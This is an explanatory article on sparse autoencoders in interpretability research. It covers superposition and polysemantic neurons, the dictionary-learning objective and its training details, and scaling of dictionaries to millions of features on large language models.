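# Sparse autoencoders: from features in language models to features in image models

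## Why single neurons mislead, and what a dictionary of features is

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few learned patterns. Many of these patterns correspond to one recognisable thing, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained model's internal computations produce its output. Researchers established it on language models in 2023 and 2024 and began applying it to image models in 2024.

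A dictionary of features is needed because studying a neural network one neuron at a time works badly. Neurons are the units a network is already divided into, so the obvious approach is to write down what each one represents, but many neurons don't fit any single description.

### Tokens, layers and activation vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It starts with a list of numbers for each token and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position. A list of two numbers describes a point on a sheet of paper, or an arrow from the centre of the sheet to that point. Similarly, a list of 512 numbers describes a point or an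 arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, which nobody can picture but where lengths and angles work as usual.

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer one activation vector matters more than the rest. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named it the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

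The residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that use it. Each block of a transformer contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all of them have to pass their results through it. There is also little reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to stand for anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour from different coordinates. There is more reason to expect a single neuron in an MLP layer to stand for something, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, but even that expectation is often wrong.

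### Neurons with several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, studied a language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one thing monosemantic.

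Image models also have neurons that respond to several unrelated things. InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined this neuron with feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image step by step until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and gleaming car fronts separately, which ruled out the possibility that the neuron was responding to some property cats and cars share, such as two round shiny things side by side.

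Polysemantic neurons make it hard to trace a computation. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately. Rare properties may also be impossible to spot in individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder revealed that their model represents Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of its training tokens. But the neuron whose activity follows Arabic most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part, so someone reading through the neurons would have missed it.

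A second finding in InceptionV1 hinted at the cause. One layer has a clean car detector, a neuron that responds to windows above wheels. Instead of keeping a separate car detector, the next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, so the network mixes two features it had already separated. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and proposed that it frees neurons for other uses. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish whether a car or a dog activated a shared neuron.

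### Directions instead of neurons

If one neuron can serve several properties and one property can occupy several neurons, the natural unit may be a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed mixture of neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent meaningful properties as such directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the activation vector as a sum of directions, one for each property, each scaled by the strength of its property. An underlying feature is a property that the model itself is supposed to represent in this way. The best-known example comes from lists of numbers that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

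The evidence supports a moderate version of the claim. Researchers have repeatedly found single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness or a model's refusal to answer, and pushing activations along those directions changes the model's behaviour accordingly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and the counterexamples. It concludes that the strong form, in which every property has a clean and universal direction, is "almost certainly false" for transformers, though many properties come close. Results are also hard to combine because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found, papers define the hypothesis differently and cite one another as support even when they study different layers and kinds of property. A dictionary of features needs only the moderate version to be true, but the method cannot find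 properties that do not lie along a direction.

### Three directions in a plane

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the assumption that a model has a direction for a property from the assumption that the property can be read back. In superposition, the first can hold without the second. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a model with three underlying features and two neurons must drop one feature or let the directions overlap.

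Suppose the network represents three features as arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. We can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. For arrows of length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for an arrow with itself and −0.5 for two arrows 120 degrees apart. ReLU, a function commonly used in neural networks, then sets every negative result to zero.

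| True strengths of the three features | Dot products | After the cut at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readings are exact, because the overlapping directions produce only negative interference, which the cut sets to zero. When two features are active at full strength, each halves the other's reading. If one is less than half as strong as the other, its reading drops to zero. When all three are active at full strength, their arrows cancel and all three readings are zero.

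So the arrangement helps only if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time. If each of the three features appears in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then about one in twenty inputs with any of these features has more than one. At 50%, the share is four in seven, and the model would do better to represent only two of the features.

Packing in more directions also causes positive interference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart, where an active feature with an active neighbour has a reading of 1.31 instead of 1. When only one feature is active, each of its neighbours still has a reading of 0.31, which setting negative readings to zero doesn't remove. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained countered this by subtracting a small amount before setting negative readings to zero, and lengthening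 the directions to compensate. Interference is easier to limit in higher dimensions, because a space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

Those small networks are the best evidence that training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial data with 20 underlying features of decreasing importance and trained networks to compress them into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always present, the networks gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and discarded the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more complex shapes. Networks without the cut at zero never stored more than five features. For three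 equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the three-spoked wheel.

The experimenters knew the underlying features in these experiments because they had made them up, but nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks, and four years later *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

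Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues showed this with a model that has one neuron, which can only be on or off. The input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron with two meanings therefore gives a lower loss, although nothing here is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to build language models with clean neurons by forcing activity to be sparse during training, but gave up the plan for this reason. The remaining option was to take an ordinary model and decompose its activations after training.

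### The dictionary-learning problem

Pulling them apart means finding directions and strengths that satisfy

$$\mathbf{x} \;\approx\; \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

for every activation vector **x** in a large sample. Each **d**ᵢ is a direction of length one, fᵢ(**x**) is the strength with which that direction is present in **x**, and **b** is a constant offset. The strengths may not be negative, nearly all of them must be zero for any given **x**, and there may be many more directions than neurons. The set of directions is the dictionary. One direction, together with the unit of the autoencoder that computes its strength, is a feature. Whether the features in a dictionary match the underlying features of the model is a question for evidence, since the equation asks only for a good and sparse approximation.

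Without the demand for sparsity, the problem would have no unique answer. The three spokes of the wheel add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation vector unchanged. For example, strengths of 1, 1, 0 give the same point as 2, 2, 1 or 5, 5, 4. If negative strengths are not allowed, the true answer is the one with the fewest non-zero strengths. (If they were allowed, −1 times the third direction would give the same point with only one non-zero strength.) A search for the sparsest answer therefore recovers both features at full strength, whereas the dot product and cut recovered them at half strength. This advantage grows with the number of features active at once. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that reads back every combination needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of that number,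 while a sparse search can succeed with a width proportional to it.

However, the search takes a lot of computation. In its exact form the problem is NP-hard, so in practice no known method solves large cases in reasonable time. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a powerful search might find structure that the model cannot use, since the model performs no such search. A sparse autoencoder estimates the strengths in one quick step, much like the model's own MLP layers. It is a weaker method, which they saw as partly an advantage.

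### From photographs to language models

The equation predates the models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to short edges at particular angles. They cut squares of 16 by 16 pixels out of ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest and trained an algorithm to reconstruct the squares from 192 learned patterns. The algorithm minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. It learned small edge-like patterns at various positions, angles and scales, much like those the brain cells respond to, although it wasn't designed to look for edges. One of the three penalties they tried, the sum of the absolute strengths, is the L1 penalty of later sparse autoencoders. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding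 with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), addressed the case with more patterns than input dimensions, which is the case that applies to superposition.

Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied the approach to transformers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, a language model from Google, after finding that its individual coordinates had no recognisable meaning. One direction tracked the word "left" as a verb, as in "he left the house". At the bottom of the model it responded to "left" in every sense, but by layer 4 it responded almost only to the verb. A simple classifier given only the strength of this direction distinguished the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a copy of BERT trained specifically to label parts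 of speech. The test covered only one word, for which the direction was an obvious match, but it showed that a dictionary could recover a meaning that was not recognisable in the individual coordinates.

*Toy Models of Superposition* then gave a reason to expect such dictionaries to work, and within months Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun tried to learn one with a method that takes little compute. Their interim report for the company Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), used artificial activation vectors built from 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, with about five directions active at a time. An autoencoder with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty recovered the directions, which mildly surprised the researchers. The results on a small language model looked so different from those on artificial data that they could not tell whether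 they had found real features. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* later reproduced the results on artificial data.

In the autumn of 2023, two studies got the method to work on real language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied it mainly to the residual stream in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues applied it to the MLP layer of their one-layer model. The first paper is also cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), because the version published at ICLR lists the authors in a different order. The following year, researchers turned to image models, returning the idea to the kind of data Olshausen and Field had started with.

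## Training a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a trained language model on a large amount of text, save its activation vectors at one layer, and train a second, much simpler network to rebuild each vector from a few features. The language model doesn't change. The autoencoder receives only the vectors, so researchers can later use the text and the model's predictions to check the features.

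### Collecting the vectors

Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer model on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. For each token, they recorded the activations of the 512 MLP neurons after negative values were set to zero. They kept 250 tokens from each passage, which gave 10 billion vectors, and shuffled them so that every training batch mixed many passages. They trained the autoencoder for one million steps of 8,192 vectors each, a little over 8 billion in all, and used no vector twice. Repeated data, or too many tokens from one passage, seemed to leave more features permanently inactive.

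Rare features are the main reason for using so much data. A typical feature in these dictionaries is active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. A one-in-a-million feature appears about 8,000 times in 8 billion vectors, but only about 50 times in 50 million. Bricken and colleagues also found that features became "sharper" with more data, though they judged this by eye.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

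The autoencoder has one hidden layer, with one unit for each feature. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder adds up the feature directions in those amounts:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, **f** is the list of feature strengths and **x̂** is the reconstruction. Each row of W<sub>e</sub> holds one feature's encoder weights, one per neuron, and each column of W<sub>d</sub> is one feature's direction. With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, each matrix has about 2.1 million entries. The vector **b**<sub>d</sub> is the constant offset in the dictionary equation, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The vector **b**<sub>e</sub> gives each feature a threshold. If a feature's entry in **b**<sub>e</sub>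 is negative, the feature stays at zero until the dot product outweighs that entry.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, without which the autoencoder could use most of its features on every input. The penalty uses the sum of the feature strengths as a substitute for the number of active features, because that number changes in jumps and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the weights change. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

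Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare. The loss above sums the squared errors over all the neurons, as in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, whereas Bricken and colleagues average them. For vectors of 512 numbers, averaging divides the reconstruction error by 512, so the same λ gives the sparsity penalty 512 times as much relative weight.

The penalty can also be reduced without switching off any features. If the decoder doubles the length of a direction and the encoder halves the corresponding strength, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls by half. Repeating this during training could bring the penalty close to zero. Both 2023 studies therefore hold every feature direction to length one. Bricken and colleagues at first rescaled the directions after each training step. This interfered with Adam, the standard optimiser they used, because Adam's updates included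 changes in length that the rescaling then undid. Before applying each update, they began removing the part that would change a direction's length, which lowered the loss slightly.

### One pass with numbers

Suppose a model has only two neurons and one activation vector is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. The dictionary contains a feature with the same direction as this vector, (0.6, 0.8). The offset is zero and λ is 0.1. The encoder weights for this feature are also 0.6 and 0.8, and its threshold is −0.05.

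The encoder takes the dot product of the vector (1.2, 1.6) and the feature's direction (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2. It then subtracts 0.05 to get a strength of 1.95. The decoder multiplies the direction by 1.95 and returns (1.17, 1.56), slightly short of the original. The squared error is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.195, so the loss is 0.1975. A second feature at right angles to the first, with direction (0.8, −0.6), has a dot product of zero with this vector. Subtracting 0.05 gives −0.05, which the encoder sets to zero, so the second feature adds nothing to the output.

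For any strength *c*, the loss is (2 − *c*)² + 0.1*c*, which is lowest at *c* = 1.95. A strength of exactly 2 would reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the loss would be higher because the penalty alone would be 0.2. Training therefore favours a strength that is slightly too low. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In their example, the true strength is 1 and λ is 1, and the best strength is one half.

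In general, the penalty lowers the strength of an isolated feature by λ/2, regardless of its original strength. A weak feature thus loses a larger share than a strong one, and a feature weaker than λ/2 drops to zero. Wright and Sharkey (2024) derived this rule in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. They also showed that if the error is averaged over the vector's dimensions, the reduction is λ/2 times the number of dimensions. They trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small open language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions, with a λ of 0.002. By their formula, each strength should fall by about 0.51, so a feature with a true strength of 2 would be read as 1.49.

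Their measurements confirmed that shrinkage is substantial in practice. In every layer except the last, the reconstructions were on average only 84% to 89% as long as the original vectors. The formula predicts that how often a feature occurs makes no difference, but frequent features needed more correction than rare ones.

If shrinkage were the only damage, researchers could train as usual and then increase the strengths. This nearly works on a toy model with known underlying features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on such a model and then refitted only the strengths of the active features. This raised the strengths by 22.5% and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap.

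Correcting the shrinkage after training helps real models much less. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer-2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 25 to 40. Wright and Sharkey tried to undo this kind of damage by learning one scale factor per feature after training. On average across layers, this removed 6% of the reconstruction error and 16% of the increase in perplexity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that rescaling and shifting the feature strengths cured the shrinkage in a one-layer model, but the result still fell well short of an autoencoder trained with the penalty applied differently from the start. They concluded that the L1 penalty also leads training to worse directions, which rescaling cannot repair. This problem was one reason for developing the newer sparsity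 rules that have largely replaced the L1 penalty.

### Dead features and the end of training

During training, some features stop activating on any input. These dead features cannot recover by themselves, because their strength is always zero. Small changes to their weights therefore don't change the loss, which leaves the optimiser no gradient for updating them. As a result, a dictionary of 4,096 features may have far fewer in use.

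Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by a procedure they call resampling. They applied it four times, after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps:

1. They listed the features that had not activated in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors.
2. They computed the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one input for each dead feature, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss. An input with three times the loss of another was thus nine times as likely to be chosen.
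3. They scaled that input to length one and made it the feature's new direction.
4. They pointed the feature's encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length among live features, and set its threshold to zero.
5. They cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates for the weights they had changed.

Each revived feature thus starts out pointing at something the dictionary reconstructs badly. Its small encoder weights make it activate only weakly at first, so it doesn't disturb the features that already work. This procedure worked better than leaving dead features alone or restarting them at random, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and applying it too often made training break down.

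Resampling also misses features that are nearly dead. Many of the dictionaries contained a cluster of features that activated on roughly one token in ten million, and almost none of these had a recognisable meaning. Bricken and colleagues regard them as a by-product of training. Neel Nanda, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model for a comment published with the paper, and found that more than half of the features belonged to such a cluster. Nearly all the features in it had the same encoder weights, and Nanda could not work out what the shared direction meant.

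No clear signal shows when to stop training. A low loss means that the autoencoder reconstructs activations well with small feature strengths, but the features may still be meaningless. Bricken and colleagues tried a single measure based on the total information needed to describe the data, but it sometimes favoured dictionaries with hundreds of features active at once. They instead trained for a fixed number of steps and compared runs by reading samples of the features, counting how many were live and how often each activated, checking the reconstruction error, and testing their methods on artificial data with known answers.

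### Two recipes from 2023

Cunningham and colleagues used the same basic loss but made almost every other choice differently. They worked on the 70-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open language models.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A one-layer transformer | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M |
| Source of the vectors | MLP layer, 512 neurons | Mainly the residual stream, 512 or 1,024 dimensions |
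| Training vectors | 8 billion, each used once | 5 to 50 million, used one to three times |
| Number of features | 512 to 131,072 | Half to eight times the length of the vector |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Separate | Tied |
| Dead features | Resampled | Not replaced |

A one-layer model is easier to study because it probably has fewer underlying features, so a small dictionary may cover more of them, and because its MLP features affect the output in a nearly linear way. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this simplicity also makes their results less likely to hold for deeper models. Cunningham and colleagues provided some evidence on deeper models by studying Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and Pythia-410M, which has 24.

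Their recipe also takes far less compute. One run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so they could train dictionaries for many layers and settings. Bricken and colleagues estimated that for a larger model, with 10,000 neurons in an MLP layer, an autoencoder with 100 times as many features as neurons would have about 20 billion parameters and might take more compute to train than the original model.

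With tied weights, the encoder uses each feature's direction as its weights for detecting that feature. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights because the direction that detects a feature should be about the same as the direction that represents it, because tying halves the memory the autoencoder needs, and because it leaves only one direction per feature to interpret. Tying did not reduce performance on the residual stream.

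The argument for giving the encoder and decoder separate weights is that detecting a feature and representing it are different tasks when features overlap. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary has three features for different kinds of text in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their decoder directions are similar, but their encoder weights point further apart, which helps the autoencoder distinguish the features.

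Separate encoder and decoder weights can prevent the autoencoder from detecting a feature when only a similar one is present. Take two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and an input that contains only the first, at strength 2. With tied weights, the dot product for the second feature is 1.92, a strong false positive. If its encoder weights are instead about (2.86, −2.14), the dot product is zero for this input and still 1 for an input along the second feature's own direction. The decoder can still add back (0.8, 0.6). In Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder weights and its direction was only 0.5, so the two do diverge in training.

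Cunningham and colleagues found that many features died when they trained on MLP layers, especially the middle and later ones. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret, which leaves fewer usable features than neurons. The researchers suspected the cause was the MLP's activation function, which cuts off negative values at zero. This leaves much of the activation space empty, so a feature can easily get stuck where no vectors lie. Using separate weights for the encoder and decoder kept more features alive.

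Bricken and colleagues got large dictionaries from an MLP layer by using separate weights, resampling and at least 160 times as much data. It is unclear which of these mattered most, because the two studies used different models and Bricken and colleagues gave informal evidence for each change rather than systematically testing them one at a time.

Later practice combined the two approaches. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) describes two common defaults, both built into SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The encoder and decoder start with the same weights but may become different during training, and the feature directions stay at length one.

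### Why not use a stronger search?

Classical dictionary learning has no encoder, so it searches for the best set of strengths for each activation vector in many small steps, then adjusts the directions and repeats. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods before settling on the autoencoder. They chose it partly because an encoder replaces the search with one multiplication and sets negative values to zero, which makes it practical to process billions of vectors. They also worried that a powerful search would find structure the language model cannot use.

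O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the quick encoder, with one linear layer and a non-linear function, cannot recover all sparse combinations of features, even when a full search could. The wheel of three directions in a plane is an example. Because the three directions add up to zero, the vector for feature 1 alone equals the vector for features 1 and 2 together plus the vector for features 1 and 3 together. An encoder that gives feature 1 a strength of 1 for both pairs must therefore give it a strength of 2, instead of 1, when it appears alone. Adding a constant solves this only if the encoder reports a strength of 1 for every input.

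O'Neill and colleagues also questioned whether meaningful features require a simple encoder. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features on GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, and had a language model describe 500 features from each and predict where they would activate. The predictions had median F1 scores of about 0.6 for both the ordinary autoencoder and a classical iterative method, and 0.83 for an autoencoder with an extra layer in its encoder. The iterative method was not well tuned, so its score is weak evidence of how well it could do, but the extra layer clearly didn't make the features less interpretable. This doesn't settle Anthropic's worry, though, because a feature can be easy for people to describe even if the language model it came from never uses it.

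A better search may also help less than the proof implies. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial activations generated from known directions. Keeping the learned dictionaries but replacing the encoder with an iterative search barely improved the results. The same search worked almost perfectly with the true directions, so the learned dictionary was the main problem.

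Classical dictionary learning found better directions than sparse autoencoders when there were at most a few hundred underlying features. With 5,000 features it also failed, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, the classical method did run with 16,384 features. Classifiers trained on its feature strengths sorted texts with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for classifiers trained on an autoencoder's. Scale is therefore a weaker objection to the classical method at moderate sizes than it seemed in 2023, but no one has shown that the method works for dictionaries with millions of features.

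### Why not train a model without superposition?

Before turning to decomposition, Anthropic's researchers tried to train language models in which each neuron responded to only one thing. They expected these models to perform worse but thought they would be worth having for research. They went as far as training models in which only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, since no two neurons can combine to represent anything, yet many neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

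The earlier example of one neuron and four features explains why, since the loss was about 0.7 when the neuron had two meanings and 0.8 when it had one. The same is true of a large layer in which neurons activate one at a time, because each neuron can still lower the loss by covering several cases roughly instead of one exactly. Bricken and colleagues concluded that sparse activity during training would not give language models neurons with one meaning each, however much performance was sacrificed.

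The cause is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for predicting tokens, which is very high when a model gives the right token a low probability. The advantage disappears under squared error. If the four-feature model is scored by the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the correct answer, both versions of the neuron have an average loss of exactly 0.5. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so training does not push their features in the same way to take on several meanings.

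Other changes to the model have had mixed results. Anthropic had earlier designed an activation function, the softmax linear unit, that made more neurons interpretable but seems to have made the rest harder to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, forced most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This made the computations behind specific tasks simpler and easier to trace. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights in such models without any decomposition.

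This work weakens the general case against building interpretable models, because the argument from the four-feature example covers only sparse activity, not sparse connections. But the OpenAI paper describes its models as extremely inefficient to train and unlikely to ever match the most capable models.

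## Choosing the size of the dictionary and the way sparsity is enforced

Training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing how many features it will have and how many of them may be active at once. The 2023 methods controlled the number of active features only indirectly, through the weight λ on the L1 penalty. Later methods control it more directly. Dictionaries have also grown from thousands of features to tens of millions.

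### Fewer active features or a better reconstruction

Researchers usually describe a trained autoencoder by two numbers. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstructions reproduce. Raising λ lowers both, so choosing λ means trading accurate reconstruction against sparsity.

If activations had one correct sparse decomposition, the curve of reconstruction against L0 might bend at the true number of active features, because reconstruction would improve quickly up to that number and slowly after it. Cunningham and colleagues varied λ and consistently found a smooth curve with no bend. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments. The curve could also be smooth because some tokens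 need more features than others, which would blur any bend in the average.

A larger dictionary gives a better reconstruction at the same L0, but its features are not necessarily better. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 OpenAI paper, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could give every activation vector its own feature. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature at a time, but reveal nothing about the model.

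The best level of sparsity depends on what the features are for. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *SAEBench* that a low L0, meaning few active features per input, often makes features easier for people to understand, while a high L0 improves reconstruction. They suggest 50 to 150 active features as a reasonable compromise.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer model and found what they call feature splitting, where several features in a larger dictionary replace a single feature in a smaller one. With a dictionary of 512 features, one feature responds to all base64 text. With 4,096 there are three base64 features, and with 16,384 there are many more.

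Two of the three features are easy to describe, since one responds more to letters and the other more to digits. They predict much the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives less weight to another digit. This makes sense because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token.

It was not obvious what activated the third feature. The first clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and only those for the third feature contained readable text. The model thus distinguishes base64-encoded text from other base64-encoded data, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

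Features in larger dictionaries are generally more specific. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which predicts words such as "denominator" and "remainder". The 16,384-feature dictionary has one for "the" in writing about machine learning, which predicts "dataset" and "classifier". Features can also merge as the dictionary grows, so splitting doesn't always produce a tree.

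Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has many very specific underlying features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes them. If so, finding the "correct" number of features matters less than it seems. But the summary can disappear as the dictionary grows. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. The larger dictionary then has no feature for punctuation in general, although the language model may use that category. They also cite earlier work in which a dictionary was doubled in size and only a third of the larger dictionary's features were new. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

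### Up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet

The 2023 studies left open whether the method would work on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training the autoencoder takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features.

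| Features in the dictionary | Share dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features. Some features counted as dead may only be rare, since a feature that activates once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not activating in such a sample.

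One variant of the L1 penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction, so the directions no longer have to stay at length one.

Templeton and colleagues planned their largest run using scaling laws, which are regular relationships between training compute and the result. The compute for an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so a fixed amount of compute allows a large dictionary with little training or a small one with more. They trained autoencoders with many combinations and noted which gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute. That loss fell roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best numbers of features and steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each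 training update, shrank as a power law, so they could extrapolate it to the larger runs.

These laws show how to get the lowest training loss, which is only a proxy for how useful the features are. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but had little confidence that the loss was the best measure. Gao and colleagues object that comparing the loss across sizes is unfair, because a larger dictionary has more directions and so reconstructs more easily.

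Gao and colleagues therefore also trained autoencoders until the loss stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, so doubling the dictionary takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and about three times as much compute. Their curves fitted much better when they assumed that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. One possible reason is that activations contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress. Larger language models also needed more features to reach the same error.

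### Keeping the strongest features

OpenAI's autoencoders use a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* strongest features and sets the rest to zero. There is no L1 penalty, so training only has to minimise the reconstruction error. Researchers can choose the number of active features directly, whereas with an L1 penalty they have to try several values of λ.

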